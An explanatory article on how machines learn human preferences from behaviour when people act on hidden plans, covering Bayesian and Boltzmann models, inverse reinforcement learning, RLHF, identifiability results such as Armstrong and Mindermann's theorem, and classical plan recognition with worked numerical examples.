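# Inferring a person's hidden plan in order to learn their preferences

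## What is a hidden plan, and how do machines learn preferences?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning whose methods use people's behaviour to estimate what they want. That behaviour might be which of two answers they pick, what they correct in a draft, or which road they drive home. Developers need these methods because it is very hard to write down what people want in a form that a program can use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Anyone can recognise a clean table, but it is unclear how to turn that judgement into a formula over the robot's sensor readings.

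Machines learn preferences from what people do, and people usually act with a further step in mind. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for two drafts of a text, one long and one short, and picks the long one. The user may like long texts, or may like short texts but intend to cut this draft into slides, for which a fuller draft is better raw material. The assistant receives the same click either way. The intention to make slides is a hidden plan, and some researchers try to infer such plans along with the preferences behind them.

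### Preferences, goals and plans

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person values X more than Y. In the entry's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to heat a room, put up a shelter or carve something. So a preference between two objects is often a preference for what one can do with them, and people can prefer a thing for its own sake or only as a means.

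Some economists look no further than the choice itself, because they think a preference is only a pattern in what people choose. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to "mentalists", is that this works for choosing between two sweets but not for choosing a university course. Which course a person chooses depends on what they believe it will lead to, so two people who want the same life may enrol in different subjects.

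A goal is the state of affairs a person is trying to bring about (a warm room), and a plan is the course of action by which they intend to get there (fetch the wood, split it, light the stove). Real plans are usually less detailed than this. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains it, people commit to an end early, fill in the means as circumstances change, and resist reconsidering at every turn. Someone can firmly intend to give a talk on Thursday and have no idea on Monday how many slides it will need. An observer can look for evidence of a plan in the many later actions it shapes if the person sticks to it, but early on there may be no complete plan to infer.

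With AI assistants, the word "plan" can also mean more than one thing. It can mean what the person is going to do next, such as cutting the draft into slides, or what the person expects the assistant to do. A user who picked the long draft may expect the assistant to stop there, or to go ahead and produce the slides. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) formalise such expectations by interpreting a trainer's punishment of a robot as a preference for the behaviour the trainer had expected over the behaviour the robot produced.

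Finally, "plan" can refer to the process that takes a person from wants to actions, including any care, haste or bias. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this process the planner. Two users who have the same tastes and both intend to make slides can still have different planners. If one reads both drafts and the other clicks on whichever loads first, they may pick different drafts.

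### States, actions and rewards

Most of the mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At any moment the world is in some state. The agent, which may be a person or a machine, takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may specify a single action or give probabilities, such as 0.7 for one action and 0.3 for another. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy.

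*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses chess as an example of a known reward function, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most of what people ask of an assistant has no such scoring rule. Preference learning has to estimate the reward function, which represents a person's preferences as numbers.

Rewards arrive over time, so there has to be a way of adding them up. In the standard setting, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out, the return of a sequence of actions is

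$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is the return the agent can expect after taking it. Value therefore depends on what the agent goes on to do. Giving up a queen earns nothing in itself, and whether it is a brilliant move or a blunder depends on the moves that follow. For the user with a talk to give, the long draft is valuable in the same way.

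### From choices back to preferences

To infer a preference from an act, one needs a rule for weighing hypotheses. Bayes' rule does this. For a hypothesis h about the person and an observed act a,

$$P(h \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(a \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the act. P(a | h) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing that act if the hypothesis is true. P(h | a) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the act. The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses and makes the posteriors add up to 1. An act changes the probabilities only if it is more likely under some hypotheses than others.

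The likelihoods have to come from somewhere, and that means assuming something about how people choose. If people always took the best option, a single slip would rule out the true hypothesis altogether. The common remedy is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, V(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, V(a'))}$$

V(a) is the value of the action, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. Take two options with values 1 and 0. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. They take the better option 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5, and this probability approaches 100% as β grows. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, in theory and in experiments, that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inferred reward. When β is set too high, even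 a careless choice counts as strong evidence of what the person wants.

Jeon and colleagues justify the formula as a description of someone who settles for "good enough". Among all the ways of choosing whose average reward is within a fixed distance of the best, the formula gives the most random one. Rawat and Rust describe a different justification from economics, in which the person may be choosing perfectly well and the choices look random only because the researcher doesn't see everything the person sees. The same formula follows from a suitable assumption about what the researcher doesn't see.

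The economists' version can include hidden plans, since a plan is one of the things an observer does not see, but it fits them badly. The usual assumption is that the unseen influences are drawn afresh for each choice, while a plan to give a talk on Thursday pushes every choice until Thursday in the same direction. The formula also leaves out learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality represents a failure to optimise, and does not in itself model someone who is still exploring or finding out what they like.

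The formula also needs a list of the options the person had. For a comparison, these are the two items the person saw. Other cases take some interpretation. When someone switches a robot off, Jeon and colleagues treat the alternative as doing nothing and letting the robot carry on, so switching it off counts as choosing a halted robot over whatever it was about to do. When someone demonstrates a task, the options are all the ways they could have performed it. Nobody observes that list, and a wrong guess about it can make the inferred reward worse.

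With just two options and β set to 1, the Boltzmann formula becomes the Bradley–Terry rule, the standard model of comparisons. If items i and j have scores r_i and r_j, then

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points is used to estimate who will win. If two items have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one. A gap of 1.39 means an 80% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring item, and a gap of 2.20 means a 90% chance. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions, so comparisons show which item someone likes better but not how much they like either.

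### Two ways of learning a reward function

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which derives behaviour from a reward function. A typical method proposes a reward function, works out how someone with that reward function would behave, compares the result with what the person did, and adjusts the proposal until the two match as closely as possible. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps. It used a model with 360 million parameters to estimate, from the routes people took, how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Recommendations based on the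 model improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A reward function also applies to roads the travellers never took, which is its advantage over simply copying their routes.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's judgements of behaviour, so nobody has to demonstrate anything. Lambert describes three steps for language models. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. Next, they show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person picks, and fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a single score. They adjust this network to make the recorded picks as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry rule. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards answers with high scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check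 the result.

The modern form of preference learning goes back to Christiano and colleagues, who asked contractors to compare video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. About an hour of human time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip, which few contractors could have demonstrated. The model scored each clip by adding up the estimated rewards within it. Others have since argued that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. The model also allowed a 10% chance that an answer was random, because raters sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

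Kaufmann and colleagues list several reasons to prefer feedback to demonstrations. One that bears directly on hidden plans is that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Feedback avoids that problem, but the person who gives it may still intend to use the answer in a way that the reward model does not account for.

### The two drafts in numbers

Two hypotheses could explain why the user in the earlier example picked the long draft. Hypothesis 1 is that they like long text. Hypothesis 2 is that they like short text but plan to cut this draft into slides. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the two hypotheses start out equally probable.

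| | 1: likes long text | 2: likes short text, plans slides |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood of picking the long draft | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Posterior after the pick | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Likelihood of then copying bullet points into a slide file | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Posterior after the copying | 0.13 | 0.87 |

Multiplying each prior by the likelihood of the pick gives 0.40 and 0.45, and dividing each by their sum, 0.85, gives posterior probabilities of 0.47 and 0.53. The assistant has learned almost nothing from the choice about which kind of user this is, because both kinds would probably have made it.

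A more careful user would not have given a clearer signal, because both hypotheses predict the same answer to the question the user was asked. By the Bradley–Terry rule, likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.9 correspond to score gaps of 1.39 and 2.20. Multiplying both gaps by a factor β represents how careful the user is, from one who clicks at random to one who never errs. For any β, the posterior for hypothesis 1 stays between 0.46 and 0.50.

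Then the user copies some bullet points into a slide file. Someone who just likes long text would rarely do that (0.1), while someone making slides would do it more often than not (0.6). Repeating the calculation with the previous posteriors as the new priors gives 0.13 for liking long text and 0.87 for making slides. This one action changed the odds by a factor of 6, while the pick changed them by a factor of 1.125. About fifteen more such picks would be needed to change the odds as much, assuming that each pick is independent evidence and the plan stays the same.

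The user then asks for the final text. Under hypothesis 1 the assistant should write at length, and under hypothesis 2 it should write only a few words per slide. If the assistant has seen only the pick and acts on the more probable hypothesis, it would write the short version and be wrong 47% of the time. After also seeing the copying, it would make the same choice and be wrong 13% of the time. A reward model that doesn't represent the plan, fitted to the pick with length as its only feature, would score the long version higher under both hypotheses.

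## Can preferences be read from behaviour without assumptions about the plan?

In the example of the two drafts, one further observation largely distinguished a user who likes long text from a user who is making slides. But there are two arguments against ignoring plans and expecting a system to learn the right preferences just by observing enough behaviour and training to predict it as accurately as possible. One is practical and concerns the data and models that developers have. The other is an argument in principle, and it holds even for a system that knows everything a person would ever do.

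### Ninety-nine boring days

The practical case comes from Steinhardt and Evans, who wrote in 2017 about misspecification, which means using a model whose assumptions rule out how the person really acts. They imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A system that understands both the goal and the plan predicts all 100, but one that understands the goal and wrongly expects the person to take two days off predicts only 98. Choosing the more accurate of the first and last systems therefore means choosing the one that is wrong about what the person wants.

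Scoring by probability leads to the same trouble. Suppose the enjoyment model gives the boring task a probability of 99% every day, including the last. The plan model favours the right action on all 100 days, but it is vague about details and gives that action a probability of only 95%, or 94%. The probabilities that the models assign to the whole record are

$$0.99^{99} \times 0.01 \approx 0.0037, \qquad 0.95^{100} \approx 0.0059, \qquad 0.94^{100} \approx 0.0021$$

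The plan model wins if it gives its prediction 95% probability each day. At 94%, the enjoyment model's likelihood is 1.8 times as high, even though its prediction is wrong on the day the goal arrives. Longer plans leave less room for error. If the goal arrives on day 1,000 and the enjoyment model gives its prediction 99.9% probability each day, the plan model has to give its own more than 99.2% to win.

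The enjoyment model goes wrong when circumstances change. If a short cut to the goal appears, the model predicts that the person will ignore it and carry on with the boring task, and an assistant built on the model might find them more tasks like it. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that developers could identify the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrate on getting those right. That may help, but a developer who knows that the prediction for day 100 matters most already knows a good deal about the plan.

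They also object that, unlike in their example, real people do not perform boring tasks in a uniform way. Someone studying for an exam goes back to the chapters they got wrong and stops when they have covered the syllabus, and a model that includes the exam should predict such details better. If including the goal makes the details of each day's work 5% more probable, the gains over 99 days multiply to a factor of about 125, which outweighs the 1.8 above.

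Steinhardt and Evans think the objection is reasonable, but they answer it with a precedent from language modelling. In practice, n-gram models, which look only at the previous few words, predicted the next word better than programs that build sentence trees, even though linguistic theory describes sentences as trees. The long, nested sentences where grammar makes a difference were too rare to affect the score much.

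Current language models still have no built-in grammar trees, so in a narrow sense the precedent has held up. But they can keep track of people and events over thousands of words, and they learned much of this by training to predict the next word. With enough text and a large enough network, the rare cases turned out to be worth learning. The comparison now lends some support to the objection, since a system trained on prediction may pick up the structure of people's plans without anyone building it in, but only if the details are in the data.

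Internet services tend to have short snapshots of many people, but a plan would show up best in a long record of one person. Suppose 100 people are each on a different day of the same 100-day plan, which consists of 99 days of a boring task and one day of something else. A website that observes each person on a single day would record 99 people doing the boring task and one doing something else. The record would be the same if 99 people loved boring tasks and one did not. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the problem with election polls. If a candidate gains two points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Companies like Google and Facebook have long records of individuals, but mainly of their online activity. Their logs would show a student reading course notes most evenings, but probably not the exam and internship that followed.

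Rohin Shah, who edited a series of posts on value learning, remarks in a note introducing the essay that the shortage of long records would not matter to someone who knew the person's entire policy. A policy also covers situations that never arise, so it would show, for instance, whether the student would still read the notes if offered the internship without having to take the exam.

### People who are mistaken or impatient

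A system with a wrong model of how people turn wants into actions can misread even a long and detailed record of behaviour. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a cafe that has already closed. A system that assumes people know all the relevant facts would infer that this person wanted a walk, since they would have known they couldn't get a drink. By similar reasoning, it would infer that someone who keeps forgetting their password likes resetting it.

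Procrastination causes a subtler error, which Steinhardt and Evans simulated. Alice has nine days to write a paper. The effort of writing counts as a loss of 1 for her, and finishing brings a reward R, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. The system has to estimate R. A rational person would write the paper on day 1 or not at all, since waiting gains nothing. Alice cares about the paper but puts it off until day 9. After six days, a standard model, which assumes that she is rational apart from random noise, assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she wrote it, the model treated her behaviour over all nine days as noise, and its estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started. A second model allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

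The second model used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1+kt) of its full value. Behavioural scientists have found that this describes people better than the usual γ^t. It also makes people change their minds. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits, one step later, are worth 30. With k = 1, the plan to join and exercise looks worthwhile from home, but once the person is at the gym, exercising looks worse than going home, which is worth 0:

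$$\text{at home: } -1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1, \qquad \text{at the gym: } -16 + \frac{30}{2} = -1$$

What people do next depends on how they handle the conflict. Someone who sticks to the original plan joins and exercises. Someone who does not foresee the change of heart joins and then goes home. Someone who does foresee it never joins. All three have the same reward function, but an observer who assumed they were rational would conclude that they value fitness to very different degrees.

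Skalse and Abate prove that even if an observer knows exactly how a person discounts future rewards and has unlimited data on their behaviour, the person's reward function can remain too ambiguous to show what a more patient person with the same reward function should do. Their result covers nearly all environments in which every episode ends.

A variation on the gym example shows how this can happen. Suppose that joining gives the person an extra 12 in satisfaction, followed one step later by a regret of 24 whether they exercise or not. From home, the two changes cancel (12 − 24/2 = 0), so every plan is worth what it was before. At the gym, both options are worse by 24, so the choice between them does not change. The person therefore behaves exactly as they did with the original rewards. Now suppose an assistant leaves out the person's impatience when advising them, using γ = 0.9. With the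 original rewards, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so the assistant should recommend it. With the altered rewards it is worth −0.7, so the assistant should recommend staying at home. The assistant cannot tell which advice is right from the person's behaviour in this setting.

### Knowing everything a person would do

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines a system with unlimited computing power and the entire policy that Shah mentions, given as a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open.

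Christiano's reason is that predictive accuracy is no longer a guide. A perfect model of a person reproduces everything they do, including their mistakes. An assistant meant to do better than the person needs to know which actions are mistakes, and a record of the actions doesn't show this. Christiano therefore considers the model of human error, which researchers often treat as a technical detail, to be the main part of the problem. He doubts that writing one down would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. He also suspects that cognitive scientists may one day conclude that the question was badly posed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly questions whether human behaviour is approximate utility maximisation at all.

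Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about his health or thinks he would relapse. Assuming that Bob values smoking predicts what he does across a very wide range of imagined situations. Yet most people who know something about addiction would hesitate to say he values it, and would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments.

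Armstrong and Mindermann stated this difficulty as a theorem. A person's planner p turns their reward function R into a policy π, so p(R) = π, and the observer sees only π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π regardless of the reward. The user who picked the long draft therefore fits all of the following descriptions.

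| Planner | Reward | What an assistant should write |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best option | Likes long text | Long text |
| Anti-rational: takes the worst option | Likes short text | Short text |
| Indifferent: takes the long draft whatever the reward | No preference | Anything |

The ambiguity also arises when users are realistic rather than anti-rational. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who chooses to call rather than fold against an opponent called Bob. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. Her reward function in one case is the negative of her reward function in the other. She is rational in both cases but estimates the odds differently.

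One could try to settle this by looking at how she makes the decision, since a procedure that starts from the cards suggests money and one that starts from Bob's manner suggests love. Armstrong and Mindermann think this might work if one knows what the symbols inside the procedure (or the brain) stand for. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent whose preferences remain unclear even when its full procedure is known. The agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keeps pressing another. One can describe the switch as brain surgery that stops the agent from doing what it wants, as a release from social obligations that had stopped it before, or as a change in which button it enjoys.

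An assistant that guesses a person's preferences wrongly can do much worse than the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result showing that, if any reward function is possible, every policy an assistant could follow risks at least half of the worst possible regret (the shortfall from the best policy). The worst possible regret is D, the gap between the best and worst policies under the reward function where that gap is widest. If the assistant's policy falls in the lower half of that range, its regret is at least D/2. If it falls in the upper half, its regret is at least D/2 under the same reward function with the sign reversed, which is also possible.

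### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not rule out pairs of planner and reward that are useless to an assistant. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines also turn a program for the policy into a degenerate pair, so degenerate pairs are about as simple as a pair can be. One such pair combines a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that greedily maximises reward with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the person does anyway.

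Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the pair people would find reasonable is more complex, because it has to include the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to treat such effects as errors and specify their size, while a degenerate planner does not have to separate errors from anything else.

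This step is weaker than the rest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. The reasonable pair may be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, because brains may contain something like wants and something like planning, and the shortest program might imitate both.

The point about signs does not depend on the conjecture. If both halves of the reasonable pair are reversed, the new pair describes a person who wants the opposite of everything but pursues it so badly that their behaviour is the same. This adds only two minus signs to the description. Physicists could add two cancelling minus signs to a theory without harm, because they use it for predictions, which would not change. But an assistant maximises the reward function separately from the rest of the pair, so a reversed sign would make it work against the person.

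### What can fill the gap

The same theorem applies to human observers, yet they judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which nobody could derive from observed behaviour alone. A grandmaster who beats a rival for prize money was presumably trying to win, but one who beats their own small child may have been trying to lose and failed. Observers can tell the cases apart because they already know what people tend to want when they play for money or with their children. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* describes this as a way of looking at people to find out what would satisfy them, and distinguishes it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which is used to predict what they will do.

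People disagree about how much one has to assume. In the discussion below Armstrong's post, one commenter argues that a few obvious facts rule out a lot. If someone picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich when they could have stabbed themselves, that already excludes the reward functions in the post's examples. Armstrong agrees that any particular absurd reward function is easy to exclude, but he worries that a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He also worries that a person who keeps adding examples until only the right one is left has in effect written it by hand. Neither of them settles how many wrong reward functions can acceptably remain. An assistant that formats documents can tolerate many more than one that designs a city, and Christiano likewise accepts that simple error models have worked in narrow tasks such as driving from A to B.

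Researchers may not need to write the assumptions down, because people's writing is full of them and language models train on it. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would choose for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is good evidence that text carries information about what people generally want, but weaker evidence about individuals, because a model could get this result by knowing only what most people prefer. If 70% of people prefer one of two lives, a system that always names the majority's choice will be right 70% of the time, while two people picked at random will agree only 58% of the time. Knowing the average preference does not reveal a plan specific to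 one user in one week, such as a plan to cut a draft into slides.

One can also ask people what they want, but this requires assuming that they answer sincerely and know themselves. In principle, their answers add nothing to Christiano's table, which already lists how the person would answer any question. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values shift with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds that someone has to decide what role a stated judgement plays. Developers may treat it as an extension of their own judgement, as evidence about some fact, or as having authority in its own right. Some questions require less self-knowledge than others. To answer "Is this for slides?", a user only has to know their own plan and have no reason to hide it.

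Watching people in several different tasks can remove a lot of ambiguity. In the gym example, the extra satisfaction and the later regret cancelled only because they were one step apart. If the regret came two steps after joining, the sum would be 12 − 24/3 = 4, and the two reward functions would lead to different behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) cites earlier work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showing that data from several environments narrows down the reward function, given a particular model of how people choose. Adding environments cannot replace that model, because the anti-rational planner with the reversed reward matches the rational one in every environment. Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data, but that requires assumptions too.

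Finally, a developer can build a system that imitates people instead of learning their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not apply to a system that only copies what people do, because it never has to split the policy into a planner and a reward. Skalse notes that a reward function used for imitation need not match the person's real intentions, so long as it helps the copying. But the copy would also have the person's limits. It would put off the paper until day 9 and do the boring task for 99 days when a shortcut was available.

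### How much of the plan has to be known

Except for pure imitation, each of these replies brings in some assumption about how people turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann express the need for one in a formula. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and it has no value until someone supplies P(p), a prior over planners. But the formula does not require anyone to find out which planner a particular person has. It averages over all of them.

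The same holds for plans in the everyday sense. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all users like long text and half like short text. Users who like long text pick the long draft 80% of the time. Users who like short text pick the long draft 90% of the time if they are making slides and 20% of the time otherwise. If a fifth of the users who like short text are making slides, they pick the long draft 34% of the time overall, and a user who picks it has a 70% chance of liking long text. If four fifths of them are making slides, they pick it 76% of the time, and the chance drops to 51%. To infer taste from the pick, the assistant has to assume something about how common such plans are, but it does not have to decide whether this user is making slides.

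A system can therefore learn people's preferences without first recovering each person's plan, but it must assume something about how plans and errors shape behaviour. A large language model may even average over possible plans implicitly, without representing any plan as such. Averaging is less useful when the assistant has to act. In the case where a fifth of users are making slides, 16% of those who picked the long draft like short text and want slides, and 14% like short text and want a short document. Even if an assistant knew for certain that a user liked short text, it would need evidence of what that user is going to do with the text to know which of these to produce.

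## How is a plan recognised from a few observed actions?

An assistant that has seen a user pick the long draft and copy bullet points into a slide file has to work out from those two actions what the user is going to do. Computer scientists call this task plan recognition, or goal recognition if they want only the goal. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), describe it as planning in reverse, because a planning program searches for actions that achieve a given goal, while a recogniser starts with some of the actions and searches for the goal and the rest of the plan.

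### Matching actions to a library of plans

Kautz and Allen published an influential general theory of plan recognition in 1986. It relies on a library that lists people's activities and the steps each one involves. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) illustrates the theory with four activities. Hiking involves going to the woods, hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank, and cashing a cheque involves only going to the bank.

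Suppose an observer sees someone get a gun. The plan library implies that hunters get guns, but not that people who get guns are hunters, so the observer can't infer the plan from the library alone. Kautz therefore assumes that the library is complete, so that every action belongs to some activity in it. The only activities in the library that involve getting a gun are hunting and robbing a bank, so the person must be doing one of these. Next, the observer sees the person go to the bank. This could be a hunter cashing a cheque on the way to the woods, but Kautz also assumes that people are engaged in as few separate activities as possible. A robbery explains both actions with one activity, while hunting and cashing a cheque are two, so the observer concludes that the person is robbing the bank.

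Kautz's program applies this reasoning one action at a time. It traces every path in the library from the new action up to a complete activity, tries to merge these paths with those from earlier actions, and keeps the groupings that need the fewest activities. If several remain, it concludes only what they have in common. The number of possible groupings can double with each new action, so as a shortcut Kautz suggests assuming that an action continues the most recently observed activity whenever it can.

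### Watching people and listening to them

Kautz's observer watches someone who is not trying to communicate. Kautz calls this "keyhole" recognition and contrasts it with "intended" recognition, in which people arrange their actions so that the observer will understand them. Both terms come from Cohen, Perrault and Allen, whose *Beyond question answering* (1982) argues that users expect question-answering systems to respond to their unstated goals and plans. For example, if a traveller asks when the train to Leeds leaves, a helpful clerk also mentions a change of platform.

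What counts as evidence of a plan depends on whether the person is trying to be understood. People who write a request choose their words to be understood, so what they leave out can be informative. A user who wanted slides would probably have asked for them. This reasoning would be a mistake with someone quietly copying bullet points, because they have no reason to make their purpose clear. Some actions fall in between, such as when a user chooses a draft knowing that the assistant learns from their clicks.

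Machines can also make their own plans easier to recognise. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström propose a way for a robot to choose the plan that best distinguishes its goal from the other goals a human teammate might think it has.

### Adding probabilities

Most people would not suspect a robbery in Kautz's example, because they know that robberies are rare. Kautz's method does not account for how common each plan is, and he acknowledges that the ability to do this is a major strength of the probabilistic approach. Charniak and Goldman developed that approach in *A Bayesian Model of Plan Recognition* (1993), for a program that interprets stories. The program first retrieves the plans that could explain the actions in the story. It then connects them in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose nodes are uncertain statements and whose links represent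 how the probability of one statement depends on others. Finally, it calculates from the network how probable each plan is given all the actions.

In the bank example, suppose that on a given day a person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going hunting, a 1 in 50 chance of cashing a cheque and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of robbing a bank. If hunting and cashing cheques are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 50,000. The innocent explanation is therefore 20 times as probable as robbery, even though it involves two activities instead of one.

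### Guessing what software users want

Lumière, a Microsoft research project that began in 1993, used Bayesian networks to infer what people were trying to do in Excel. Before building the system, the team tested how well human experts could do this. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how volunteers worked on spreadsheet tasks while an expert in another room watched their screen and typed advice. The expert did not know what the tasks were, and the volunteers thought the advice came from an experimental help system.

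The experts were able to identify volunteers' goals but were usually unsure of them, and sometimes understood what a volunteer was doing only after some confusion. Bad advice did harm because volunteers took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The expert saw them using those features, took this as confirmation of the guess, and gave more advice of the same kind. People who have just read about a feature are likely to try it whatever their goal is, so in Bayesian terms, their trying it should barely change the probabilities of the possible goals. The experts gradually became more cautious and learned to write things like "if you are trying to do x, then...".

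The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems that users might have. It looked for signs such as a sudden pause, a search through several menus or an undone command, and it gave older actions less weight because the user might have moved on to another task. If the user typed a question, it combined the words with the evidence from their actions. It separately estimated the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment, and offered unrequested help only when this probability passed a threshold the user could adjust.

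Microsoft released a descendant of the prototype in 1997 as the Office Assistant, remembered by many people as the paperclip Clippy. It covered thousands of goals, but it considered only the most recent actions, ignored them when the user typed a question, and kept no lasting record of the user's skills. It used the inferred goals only when someone asked for help. Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project* that the unrequested tips came from a fairly simple set of rules, and that the researchers had worried the tips would distract people. Clippy's reputation for interrupting is therefore weak evidence against goal inference, which did not control the interruptions.

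### Comparing the costs of plans

A plan library has to contain every plan in advance. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a list of candidate goals and a description of what each action requires and changes. A planning program can then construct plans as needed. Their first method accepted a goal only if an optimal plan for it included the observed actions, so a single detour could rule out the right goal.

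Their 2010 method gives each goal a probability instead. For a candidate goal G and observed actions O, it compares c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan that includes those actions in the order observed, with c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between them determines the likelihood:

$$\Delta = c(G, O) - c(G, \text{not } O), \qquad P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta}}$$

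The likelihoods come from applying the Boltzmann formula to two options, doing the observed actions or not doing them, with a lower cost counting as a higher value. Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with the priors.

Suppose the user who copied the bullet points is either preparing slides for a talk or finishing a report, and every action counts as one step. Copying saves work if the user is making slides, because they would otherwise have to retype the points, but it is an unnecessary step if they are writing a report.

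| | Slides | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan that includes the copying | 6 | 9 |
| Cheapest plan that does not | 8 | 7 |
| Difference Δ | −2 | 2 |
| Likelihood at β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Posterior with equal priors | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The likelihoods happen to add up to 1 here, so with equal priors the posteriors equal the likelihoods. If only one user in ten makes slides, the posterior for slides falls to 0.45.

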